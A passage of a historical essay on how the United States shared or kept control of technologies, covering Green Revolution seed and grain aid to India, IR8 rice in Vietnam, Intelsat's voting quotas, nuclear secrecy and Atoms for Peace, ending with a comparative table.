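While India was buying seed from Mexico, Johnson was deciding a few months at a time how much American grain to send it. India had come to depend on that grain, and the monsoon failed in 1965 and again in parts of the country in 1966. Johnson believed the Indian government was neglecting farmers in favour of heavy industry. In November 1965 his agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, met India's food minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, in Rome to agree on reforms. According to The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine*, Johnson wanted to avert a disaster and make Indian farming self-reliant.

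Johnson also wanted less criticism from India of his war in Vietnam. The Miller Center's *No "One-Way Deal"* (1966) records that in February 1966 he told Freeman an agreement on aid could not be a "one-way deal". The next month, officials announced $1 billion of food aid over 18 months. In November, Freeman recommended another 1.2 million tons, but Johnson refused to act until Congress came back. The next morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he complained about the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi. He said he did not want to write her foreign policy, but the least the Indians could do before an American election was "quit kicking us".

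Bowles (1966), the American ambassador in New Delhi, protested in *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that 2 million tons he had requested in August were still on hold. He warned that fewer ships would arrive in January, when the shortage would be worst, and wrote that the "short-tether policy" had made rational planning impossible. Indian ministers were being attacked so much at home for depending on America that they had begun to understate what they needed. Johnson released 900,000 tons in December.

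The effect of the pressure is hard to judge. India increased its farm budget by more than a third in 1966–67, and AID took this as a sign that its conditions worked. But Bowles reported in the same telegram that Indian farming was already improving faster than anyone had expected. Johnson dismissed him as the ambassador "from India", though the embassy had checked its findings with a World Bank team. Subramaniam had also favoured the new seeds before the Rome meeting, so Johnson may have been pressing the government to make changes it had already begun.

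Johnson could use grain to bargain with India because he could withhold the next shipment. He could not do the same with the wheat seed, which came from Mexico and which India needed to buy only once. Fertiliser gave Washington another source of influence. Gaud described a loan to Pakistan made on the condition that private dealers distribute more fertiliser.

Gaud coined the name "Green Revolution" in that speech, at a Washington hotel on 8 March 1968. He contrasted it with the "Red Revolution" of the Soviets and the "White Revolution" of the Shah of Iran. He was also asking for money. Congress had cut the economic aid request by nearly 30% the previous year, the House had passed the aid programme by only eight votes, and the war in Vietnam was going badly. The agency he led had joined the work late, but the name made the work sound like an achievement of American foreign aid.

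### IR8 in North Vietnam

American officials promoted IR8 in South Vietnam partly to win over farmers during the war. The area under modern rice grew from about 23,000 hectares in 1968–69 to 452,000 two years later, according to Vietnam Agriculture and Nature (2025). In 1969 the American press discovered that North Vietnam was growing IR8 too. Bookforum's review of Cullather's book describes how members of Congress then worried that Cuba or China would get the seed next, and how the CIA had to assess whether the communist countries might pull ahead in grain.

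Nobody has shown exactly how the seed got to Hanoi. *New Rice Unsuccessful In North Vietnam*, a N.Z. Press Association report from September 1970, quoted Allied experts who suspected East Pakistan, which had ordered more seed than it seemed to need. IRRI was giving IR8 to many countries, and any of them could pass it on. As with wheat, one sack was enough to start a national supply. IRRI could not recall the seed, just as a developer cannot recall the published weights of an AI model. China had little need for smuggled IR8 because its own breeders had released a short rice in 1959.

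North Vietnam benefited less from IR8 than South Vietnam did. After growing it for more than two years, North Vietnam still had to ration rice. Allied experts said that its weather allowed only two crops a year instead of three, that it lacked fertiliser and irrigation equipment, and that floods had ruined much of an autumn harvest. They had an interest in belittling the enemy's farming, but their explanation fits what IR8 needs to yield well. Withholding fertiliser and pumps would have hurt North Vietnam more than any attempt to withhold the seed.

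People on both sides of the Vietnam War valued the rice. An American who had worked in the Mekong Delta in 1969 returned two decades later and met Tran Van Rang, who had been the local Viet Cong political officer. According to Rice Today's *I remember Honda rice*, Rang told the American that the new seeds were the reason he had decided not to have him killed.

### What the seed did for harvests and incomes

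India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1964 to over 17 million in 1968 and over 20 million in 1970. Cullather doubts that the new seed was responsible for the record harvest of 1968. In History News Network's *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy*, he cites CIA analysts who thought farmers had planted too little of the new wheat to explain the increase and pointed to better weather. He adds that cheap American grain had been causing Indian farmers to stop growing wheat, and that they returned to it when shipments fell in 1967.

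These are good reasons not to conclude much from one harvest after two years of drought. They are weaker over a longer period, because output kept rising through good and bad monsoons and reached about 95 million tonnes in 2012. Economists have tried to separate the effect of the new seed from that of irrigation, fertiliser and prices by estimating what would have happened without the new seed.

*Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) uses records of new crop varieties and a model of world food markets to estimate what would have happened if developing countries had gained no new varieties after 1965. In that scenario, yields in developing countries in 2000 were about 20 to 24% lower, crop prices were 35 to 66% higher, and people in those countries ate 13 to 14% fewer calories.

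Consumers generally gained from lower prices, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Suppose two farmers each spend $80 to grow a tonne of wheat and sell it for $100. New seed then cuts the first farmer's cost to $60, and the larger national harvest lowers the price to $85. The first farmer's profit rises from $20 to $25. The second farmer's dry land does not suit the new wheat, so the cost stays at $80 and the profit falls to $5.

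The study began as an initiative of CGIAR, the network that funds IRRI and CIMMYT, so its sponsor had an interest in the result. A critic writing for IATP, an American institute that studies farm and trade policy, argues that correlation does not prove causation and denies that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of the fall in hunger. A market model does depend heavily on its assumptions about how farmers and buyers respond to prices.

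Later work relied less on such assumptions. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) used the fact that breeders produced good varieties of wheat and rice much earlier than good varieties of crops such as cassava. Countries that mainly grew wheat or rice therefore benefited earlier, for reasons that had little to do with their own policies, so the economists could compare their progress with that of countries still waiting for better varieties.

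"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" found that high-yielding varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. Without that increase, yields would be 31% lower (1 − 1/1.44), a larger effect than in the 2003 model, though over a longer period. The paper estimates that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in developing countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, and their combined population would have been 223 million larger. The lost output would have totaled $83 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year.

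Their method could still mislead if the wheat and rice countries, many of them in Asia, would have grown faster anyway for reasons the economists did not control for. They also calculated that without any Green Revolution, income per person might have been half its present level, but called that scenario somewhat implausible. Blattman's *The most important economic event of the past century* quotes both the figure and the warning. The estimate for a ten-year delay is more credible because it stays closer to differences that actually occurred.

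### What came back to the United States

American farmers also benefited from the Mexican programme. In *Hidden Harvest* (1996), Pardey and colleagues traced the pedigrees of wheat grown in the United States and found that by the early 1990s about a fifth of the country's wheat land was planted with varieties descended from CIMMYT wheat. They estimated the gain to the American economy from 1970 to 1993 at between $3.4 billion and $13.4 billion, while the US government had spent about $71 million on CIMMYT's wheat research since 1960.

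The range is wide because a variety has many ancestors, so CIMMYT can be credited with the whole improvement (the high figure) or only a share of it (the low figure). The study came from the International Food Policy Research Institute, itself a CGIAR centre, at a time when the US government was cutting aid. Even so, the low estimate is nearly 50 times the cost. Unlike a GPS signal used abroad, seed that foreigners had improved could come back and raise American harvests. Nobody could have planned on this return in 1943, since Borlaug had not yet heard of Norin 10, so it does little to explain American generosity, though it did reward it.

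### Fertiliser, water and land

The new varieties needed plenty of fertiliser and irrigation. Gaud expected Pakistan to need 430,000 tons of fertiliser in 1969, up from 30,000 in 1960, and said that India was spending the equivalent of a fifth of its foreign exchange earnings on fertiliser and the materials to make it. Perkins adds that factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas and that farmers need electricity or diesel to pump water. India thus exchanged some of its dependence on American grain for dependence on imported fertiliser and fuel, which was a burden, especially after oil prices jumped in 1973. Still, several countries sold fertiliser and India could build its own plants, so no single president could control its supply.

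Farmers with irrigation and credit gained first, and many with neither fell behind. Cullather blames rising rents after Pakistan's 1968 harvest for a revolt that brought down the military ruler, Ayub Khan, though students and city workers led much of it. The gap varied from place to place. Macmillan's *Intensified Agriculture and the Green Revolution* notes that the greatest successes came in Asian countries where many peasants owned land, and that even families with tiny farms could gain a good deal. This suggests that land ownership mattered at least as much as the seed.

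The environmental damage is harder to blame on bad policy alone. Intensive farming drained groundwater in parts of India, and herbicides killed wild plants that had been poor villagers' main source of vitamin A. Nitrogen fertiliser also releases nitrous oxide, which Perkins says traps 300 times more heat than carbon dioxide. However, growing the same amount of grain with the old seed would have taken far more land.

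*Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution* (Stubblefield, 2026) lists the loss of older crops among the main drawbacks. The new wheat and rice displaced most of India's native varieties, which left its harvests more exposed to disease. The loss also threatens breeding, because breeders cannot cross varieties that no longer exist. Dee-geo-woo-gen and the Japanese ancestor of Norin 10 were obscure local plants until breeders found a use for them.

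### Rules that keep seed shared

In 1971 governments, foundations and international agencies founded the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called CGIAR, to finance IRRI, CIMMYT and similar centres. These centres keep large collections of old and new varieties. In 2013 CIMMYT held about 138,000 wheat samples and gave seed free to researchers, companies and public institutes in any country.

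At first this sharing relied mainly on custom. Since 2004 it has also had a legal basis in the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which governments adopted in November 2001. Members put public samples of 64 crops and forage plants, including wheat and rice, into a common pool. CGIAR's centres have offered their collections on the same terms since 2006. The United States joined the treaty in 2017.

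Anyone who takes a sample from the pool signs a standard contract. A company may breed from the sample and sell what it produces, but it may not claim rights that stop others from getting the original sample. If it sells a new variety and bars other breeders from using it, it owes 0.77% of sales to a fund that supports farmers in developing countries. If it leaves the variety open for further breeding, any payment is voluntary.

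Other laws encourage breeders to restrict access to their seed. Under a 1961 international convention, a breeder can get the exclusive right to sell a new variety for a number of years. Competitors may still use the variety to breed new ones, but a 1991 revision made it harder for farmers to save its seed. World Trade Organization rules have required members to protect plant varieties in some form since 1995. India met that requirement in 2001 with a law that lets farmers save, exchange and sell seed of protected varieties as long as they do not sell it under the brand name.

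American patents can restrict farmers more than breeders' rights do. Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, expecting many to carry Monsanto's patented resistance to weedkiller. He planted them, sprayed the field and saved seed from the surviving plants for later seasons. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had infringed the patent, because buying a bean did not give him the right to make copies of it. Bowman had to pay Monsanto $84,456. IRRI had no patent on IR8, and an American court could not have enforced one in North Vietnam.

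## Opening on conditions: Intelsat and nuclear technology

Nobody could attach new terms to IR8 once it was growing abroad. The United States kept much more control over communications satellites and nuclear reactors, because other countries needed American rockets, fuel or engineers to use them. It shared both technologies, but with conditions. It let other countries buy into a satellite system in which an American company held most of the votes. It kept nuclear technology secret for years, even from its closest ally, and then supplied reactors to countries that promised not to make bombs with them.

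### Why the United States wanted partners in space

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States had better communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how to catch up. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a worldwide satellite network. Kennedy announced both to Congress that May.

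The telephone company AT&T already planned its own satellite network. Its satellites would fly at medium altitude, where each one moves across the sky and out of view, so AT&T would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations to track them. A geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. It can reach about a third of the planet, and a poor country could join the network with one antenna pointed at one place. AT&T had little reason to serve poor countries, since most calls ran between the United States and Europe. The State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on a matter of Cold War strategy, and the armed forces liked the simple, portable ground stations that geostationary satellites allowed.

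Congress settled the question with the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. The law called for a commercial system built "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", with attention to poorer ones. A private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), would represent the United States. Telephone companies could own up to half of Comsat, and the public would own the rest. Each group elected six directors and the president appointed three. All the directors had to be American citizens. The president supervised Comsat's dealings with foreign governments, and the US government could still build separate satellites for its own special needs.

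Forethought stresses that the United States made this commitment without consulting other governments and without much pressure from them. But the network could not have worked without their consent. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and in most countries a state telephone monopoly would control the local station. Governments also allocated radio frequencies at international conferences where each country had one vote. Without foreign partners, a communications satellite could not connect Americans to anyone abroad, whereas a GPS receiver works without the local government's agreement.

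### Sixty-one votes in a hundred

Intelsat began on 20 August 1964 under agreements meant to be temporary. The treaty, published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave each of 19 prospective members a quota that set its share of the costs and the satellites, and its votes on the governing committee. The planners expected the system to cost $200 million.

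| Member | Quota and votes | Share of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0% | $122.0 million |
| Britain | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9% | $19.8 million |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | $17.0 million |

Forethought puts the American share of Intelsat at 60.1%, but the treaty's quotas add up to 100% only if that share is 61.0%. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because of its calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

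New members reduced existing members' quotas proportionally, but the treaty limited newcomers to a combined 17%. Comsat's 61.0% share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), and since most decisions needed only a simple majority, Comsat could win them alone.

Comsat, the largest member, originally held 61 of the committee's 100 votes, and the foreign members held the other 39. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, required 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, so Comsat needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters affecting the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5 votes more than the largest member held, and Comsat could act with the support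 of those three countries even if all of Europe objected. The foreign members could not act without Comsat, because a valid meeting also required 8.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 69.5 in all.

According to Forethought, most decisions were unanimous. That may reflect good relations, but members also have little reason to insist on a vote when they can predict the result.

Comsat managed the system as well as dominating the votes. It proposed the satellite designs, drafted the budgets and signed the contracts.

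### What the members got for their money

Members paid for Intelsat both as owners and as customers. The committee set a single rate per unit of satellite capacity, high enough to cover running costs, repay the cost of the satellites and give the owners a return on their capital. It returned the part of the rate that covered capital to members in proportion to their quotas. Suppose these capital charges come to $50 million in a year. A member that uses 10% of the capacity pays $5 million of them. If it also owns 10% of the system, it gets $5 million back, but if it owns only 5%, it gets $2.5 million back and in effect pays the rest to the other owners.

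Foreign members also got technical information. Any member could use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, though only to make equipment for Intelsat. The treaty excluded inventions related to rockets. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead, so the United States offered to launch satellites for its partners without teaching them how to launch their own.

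Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could apply to join Intelsat. In the White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966), President Johnson directed American agencies to encourage the building of ground stations that would link less developed countries to the system. By February 1969 Intelsat had 67 members, according to Comsat meeting materials (1969).

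The United States wanted a single worldwide system, and for more than a decade Intelsat had almost no international competition. The Soviet Union did not start its rival organisation, Intersputnik, until 1971, and Intersputnik stayed small. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, carried 240 telephone calls or one television channel across the Atlantic. Engineers designed it to last 18 months, but it worked for 42. In 1967 Intelsat's satellites carried the first live television programme broadcast around the world, and in 1969 they carried television coverage of the Moon landing.

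Comsat could have paid for the whole system without its partners' money. The partners covered $78 million of the original estimate, but Comsat had already raised $200 million from American investors in June 1964, and more people wanted shares than could buy them. The partners were more valuable for their ground stations, their telephone traffic, and the impression that other countries had freely chosen the American system than for their money.

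Grosselin, writing in a US Space Force journal, argues that American presidents put cooperation with newly independent countries ahead of short-term profit. The choice of a system that reached poor countries supports his argument. But American companies did not have to sacrifice much, as the satellite contracts show.

### Who built the satellites

The treaty required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price. Comsat was to spread work among members in rough proportion to their quotas only when bids were about equal in price, quality and delivery time. American companies had built nearly all the communications satellites that existed, so competing bids were rarely equal.

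The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reports that foreign companies, mostly West European, got none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third. Foreign members owned at least 39% of the system throughout, so they were mainly paying for satellites made in the United States. Their companies' share of the work rose to between 28% and 37% for the fourth generation, although Comsat gave the main contract to an American firm, Hughes.

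Intelsat bought from the cheapest competent supplier, which kept prices down for everyone, including the Europeans. This also made it hard for European companies to become competent, because they could not win satellite contracts without having already built a satellite. In June 1967 France and West Germany decided to gain that experience at their own expense by building two communications satellites, called Symphonie.

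The CIA thought the European governments wanted to catch up with American industry, win a bigger share of Intelsat's contracts and avoid a minor role in satellite communications. It took the higher foreign share of the fourth-generation contracts as some evidence that the plan was working. France also hoped to use satellites to serve French-speaking Africa. A history of European satellites published by the European Space Agency describes similar worries about American industrial and military dominance.

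Symphonie's budget rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970, partly because the two governments insisted on dividing the work equally and had to keep reshuffling contracts. The satellites had to be light enough for Europa II, a European rocket still in development, so the designers dropped one of three planned transmitting antennas.

### The price of an American launch

A month after the Franco-German agreement, the Johnson administration revised its rules on helping foreign satellite programmes. Under *Policy Concerning U.S. Assistance in the Development of Foreign Communications Satellite Capabilities* (Rostow, 1967), agencies could refuse to export satellites, rockets, parts, detailed drawings or launch services if the buyer meant to use them in a way that would undermine the single global system. Officials did not have to take a buyer's word about its intentions. The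 rules did not restrict ground stations, which only made Intelsat more useful.

The same policy encouraged selected allies to use the Pentagon's communications satellites, usually at the allies' expense, instead of building their own military systems. For both civilian and military satellites, Washington offered allies a service so that they would have less reason to acquire the capability to provide it themselves.

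After the Europa rocket failed, France and West Germany had to turn to NASA to launch their Symphonie satellites. Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie* explains that NASA would launch them only if they were used for experiments and humanitarian work, not commercially. Symphonie could therefore no longer compete with Intelsat. The first satellite went up in December 1974.

The condition protected Intelsat from one small competitor but gave Europeans a strong argument for having their own rocket. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* calls the American terms "draconian" and credits them with starting the Ariane programme, which ministers from ten European countries approved in July 1973. Hubert Curien, who headed the French space agency and later ESA, also thought Symphonie had helped lead to Ariane, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. Both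 accounts come from companies that build European rockets and satellites, and European governments had been trying to develop a rocket long before NASA set its terms. The restriction probably convinced more of them to try again after Europa. Ariane first flew in 1979 and launched a satellite for Intelsat in 1983. Europe later built Galileo for a reason similar to the one behind Ariane.

### How the American share fell

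The United States had accepted in 1964 that its control of Intelsat would not last. Forethought explains that American negotiators wanted to make the early choices, especially the type of satellite, while their country had a technological monopoly. Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position later, so they accepted a temporary agreement that obliged the United States to call a conference on a permanent one.

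The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and took more than two years. The permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, when Intelsat had more than 80 members, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*. The agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system. Every country had one vote in an assembly, but a board with votes weighted by use kept control of daily business. Comsat had to hand over management by 1979.

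The members also agreed to allow regional satellite systems. The CIA reported in 1970 that, under the compromise, a regional system must not interfere with Intelsat's signals or cause it "significant economic harm". Nobody had defined that phrase or settled what counted as a region. France argued that countries with a common language and history could form a region, which would have let it serve its former African colonies.

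Under the permanent rules, each member's share depended on its use of the satellites. Comsat's share had fallen to 23% by the mid-1980s, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. In 1996 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that it was 19%, still the largest of any member. The United States lost influence largely because other countries were using the system more, as Washington had wanted in 1964.

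Intelsat did well in the meantime. The Cato Institute reports that it had 109 members by the mid-1980s and had cut its rates a dozen times in 20 years. Its capacity over the Atlantic grew by an average of 35% a year from 1965 to 1982, or about 160-fold overall (1.35¹⁷).

Some members still wanted their own satellites. The European organisation Eutelsat, the Arab countries' Arabsat and Indonesia's Palapa served routes that mattered to their owners, who could choose the equipment, coverage and suppliers. In 1984 President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat, and in 1988 the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic.

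Intelsat charged the same rate everywhere, so competition on busy routes forced it to cut prices in poor countries as well. This helped those countries but made Intelsat less attractive to its richest members. The United States also had less reason to court developing countries after the Cold War. In its report on a privatisation bill, the Senate Commerce Committee argued that only a treaty organisation had once been willing to take the financial risk of a global satellite system, but that several companies now did so. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) describes the law that followed in 2000, which called for Intelsat's full privatisation and made its access to the American market depend on it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

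### The law that shut out Britain

The United States at first treated nuclear technology very differently. British research had helped persuade American officials in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain merged its work with the American project, and British scientists helped design the bomb at Los Alamos. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

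Congress ended that cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The law gave the US government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and classified most knowledge about producing or using it. It barred the government from exchanging information with any country, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed secrets abroad could face the death penalty in the worst cases.

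Most members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreements with Britain. Early in 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed uranium samples to Soviet agents. After that, sharing nuclear information with Britain looked like another way for secrets to reach Moscow.

The policy did not stop the Soviet Union or Britain from getting the bomb. As Vermeer recounts, some American policymakers had expected to keep their monopoly indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. Britain tested one in 1952, after spending years and a great deal of money repeating work its scientists had already done in America. In 1958 Congress changed the law, and the United States and Britain resumed cooperation on weapons. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, so the United States had less to lose by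 sharing.

### The Baruch Plan

While Congress debated secrecy, the Truman administration offered to put atomic energy under international ownership. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946.

Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. National governments would keep only safer work, such as medical research, under licence. An earlier report by American officials and scientists had explained why inspection alone would not be enough. If countries may run their own enrichment plants, inspectors have to prove misuse, but if only the authority may own such plants, finding one in national hands is proof of a violation.

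Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give its knowledge to the authority. Baruch added that punishment for breaking the rules must be certain and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. Foreigners would survey its uranium and inspect its industry while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have a large say in when the controls were good enough for them to give up those bombs. Without a veto, the Soviets would also be in a permanent minority on a body full of American allies. Their delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and governments would then agree on how to check compliance. The United States was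 the only country with a stock to destroy, and it would have had no way to find out whether others were building one.

Each government was asking the other to accept the dangerous period. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. Stalin already had a large bomb programme and information from spies, so he might have refused even better terms. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

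The Baruch Plan would have opened nuclear technology further than Intelsat opened satellite communications, because other countries would have shared the benefits and also the ownership and control of the dangerous parts. The plan is some evidence that a state may consider giving up a decisive advantage. But the United States would have given up nothing until other countries had accepted its terms, and historians still disagree about whether Truman's government expected them to accept.

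### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower changed course in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that nuclear powers give uranium and other material to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The next year, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let the United States supply other countries with reactors, fuel and information if they promised not to use them for weapons.

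Secrecy about reactors was by then much less useful, because the Soviet Union and Britain had their own and might win customers and friends by exporting them. Eisenhower also wanted to show that the United States offered the world something besides bombs. These motives resemble the reasons for promoting GPS and Intelsat, but they began to shape policy only after the American monopoly ended.

The United States signed agreements with several dozen countries, opened a reactor school for foreign engineers near Chicago and released large amounts of technical information at a 1955 conference in Geneva. Under the early agreements, it typically leased each country no more than 6 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%.

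Engineers could only partly separate reactor technology from bomb technology. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and almost all the rest are uranium-238. Removing 825 of the uranium-238 atoms leaves 7 in 175, or 4%, which is enough for a power station. A bomb needs about 90%, so reactor fuel cannot explode like one. But getting from 4% to 90% means removing only about 167 more atoms. Most of the enrichment is already done, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can do the rest. The United States therefore sold enriched uranium abroad but kept its enrichment technology secret.

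Plutonium is harder to separate from civilian use. Any reactor fuelled with uranium turns some of it into plutonium, and a country that can extract the plutonium chemically can use it in a bomb.

### How safeguards work

Countries that accepted American reactors also had to accept safeguards, meaning records, seals, cameras and inspections that let outsiders check whether nuclear material was missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over these checks. Eisenhower had imagined the agency as a bank for nuclear fuel, but its main work became inspection and technical help.

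Inspectors keep accounts much as an auditor does. If *B* is the material at the start of a period, *R* what arrives, *S* what leaves and *E* what remains at the end, the unexplained difference is

*D* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*.

Suppose a plant starts with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 190 and has 44 left. Then *D* is 6 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb, so inspectors would want an explanation.

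Measurements of nuclear material are never perfect, and the errors grow with the amount a plant handles. An error of 1% on 200 kilograms is 2 kilograms, but on 8,000 kilograms it is 80, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors can count the fuel rods at a small reactor and be fairly sure that none are missing. They have much more trouble accounting for the material at a large plant that dissolves spent fuel and handles plutonium in liquids and powders.

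Safeguards inspectors also cannot take back plutonium that a country has diverted. They can only report the diversion, and other governments have to decide what to do.

### India's test in 1974

Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor in 1956, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started operating near Bombay in 1960. India promised both countries to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not yet exist when they made the deal and neither supplier required inspections.

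CIRUS ran on natural uranium and produced up to 40 megawatts of heat. Such a reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat. At full power for 250 days a year, CIRUS would make about 9 kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb. In the mid-1960s, India opened a plant to extract plutonium using a chemical process that the United States had made public. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in American nuclear programmes.

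On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, of the kind that might be used to dig canals or reach natural gas. The claim was not absurd, since the United States and the Soviet Union had studied such uses, but the same device could also destroy a city. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach of their agreement. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

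Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules in 1978. Buyers of listed equipment had to accept safeguards and promise not to use it for any nuclear explosion, whatever its stated purpose. Suppliers also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium. An American law passed the same year required most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, including those they had built themselves.

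India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel to Tarapur, an American-built power station that it had promised to supply for 30 years. France took over as supplier in 1982. Because other suppliers were available, Washington could not change India's policy by withholding fuel. In 2008 the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule requiring inspection of every site, and the group agreed.

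CIRUS and American training almost certainly brought India's first test forward. India had capable scientists and later built a larger reactor of its own, so it might still have made a bomb without that help. Overall, Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but that it also produced much of the system that now limits them. Dozens of countries could build a bomb, and ten have done so, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons.

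### Sharing the benefits and keeping the weapon

Atoms for Peace gave other countries access to reactors, nuclear medicine and training while the United States expanded its own nuclear arsenal. The United States had about 1,200 warheads in 1953, the year Eisenhower proposed the program, and more than 18,000 in 1960.

Allies of the United States could benefit from its nuclear weapons without learning how to make them. By the early 1970s the United States had stationed about 7,000 warheads in Europe, some for use by allied forces in a war, but American troops guarded them and only the American president could authorise their release. Britain was an exception after 1958, when it began to receive American weapon designs. The United States treated rockets similarly, selling launches but withholding the technology.

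GPS, the Internet and the new wheat and rice are well-known examples of shared technology because they spread, so a list of only such cases would suggest that the leading country usually shares its technology. In 1946 the United States had many of the reasons for sharing nuclear technology that later led it to promote GPS. It was far ahead, information about reactors was easy to copy, allies wanted it, and secrecy would push them to build their own. Congress still chose secrecy, even towards a country that had helped develop the bomb. Those reasons may be enough to open a civilian service, but they did not persuade the United States to share a weapon that it thought would decide the next war.

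Military and civilian uses were easier to separate for nuclear technology than for rockets, because hardly anyone outside the military had a use for the bomb itself. The United States could withhold the bomb without losing customers for reactors or fuel. But the same rocket could launch a satellite or serve as a missile, and the United States lost European goodwill and eventually part of the launch market because of the limits it put on launches.

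## Why governments opened these technologies

The United States usually opened one part of a technology and kept control of another, sometimes immediately and sometimes after decades.

| What foreigners got | Years from first development to opening | What the owner kept | Could the owner reverse it? | Best-supported motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS without the deliberate error | 27 (1973–2000) | The encrypted signal; local jamming | Yes, until new satellites lacked the feature | Worldwide use of GPS, once the Pentagon could jam locally |
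| Internet protocols | About none; researchers published as they worked | A classified secure version | No | Connecting unlike research networks |
| An end to US oversight of domain names | 47 from the first network, 18 from the promise | Legal power over ICANN and Verisign | Hardly | Keeping the naming system away from the ITU |
| Short wheat | About 11 (1952–63) | Nothing in the seed; control of grain aid and loans | No | Hunger, for the breeders; fear of communism, for Washington |
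| A share in communications satellites | 3 (1961–64) | 61% of the votes; rocket technology | Partly, by refusing launches | A single American-led system with willing partners |
| Nuclear reactors | 13 (1941–54) | Bombs and enrichment plants | The fuel, yes; the knowledge, no | Competition with Soviet and British reactors |

The starting dates are judgement calls. GPS planners had civilian use in mind from 1973, and the delay in opening GPS looks much shorter if it is measured only to the first civilian signal. Even so, GPS accuracy and reactors, which worried the military most, took more than a decade to open, while satellites and protocols took three years or less. Domain names don't fit this pattern, because Washington kept its power over them longest but never formally used it.

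The US government mostly set conditions when it still had something to withhold, such as grain for India or fuel for reactors. It could not have enforced conditions on a published protocol or on wheat already growing in Pakistan. GPS doesn't fit this pattern well, because the Pentagon could in principle have encrypted the civilian signal and sold the keys.

### A rule for when opening pays

A list of motives does not explain why a government acts in one year and not another. The following rule is a home-made device for weighing them, not an established result. Opening pays when

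*S* + *D* > *C* + *H* + *L*.

- *S* is what foreign use returns to the owner, such as markets, control of a standard or goodwill.
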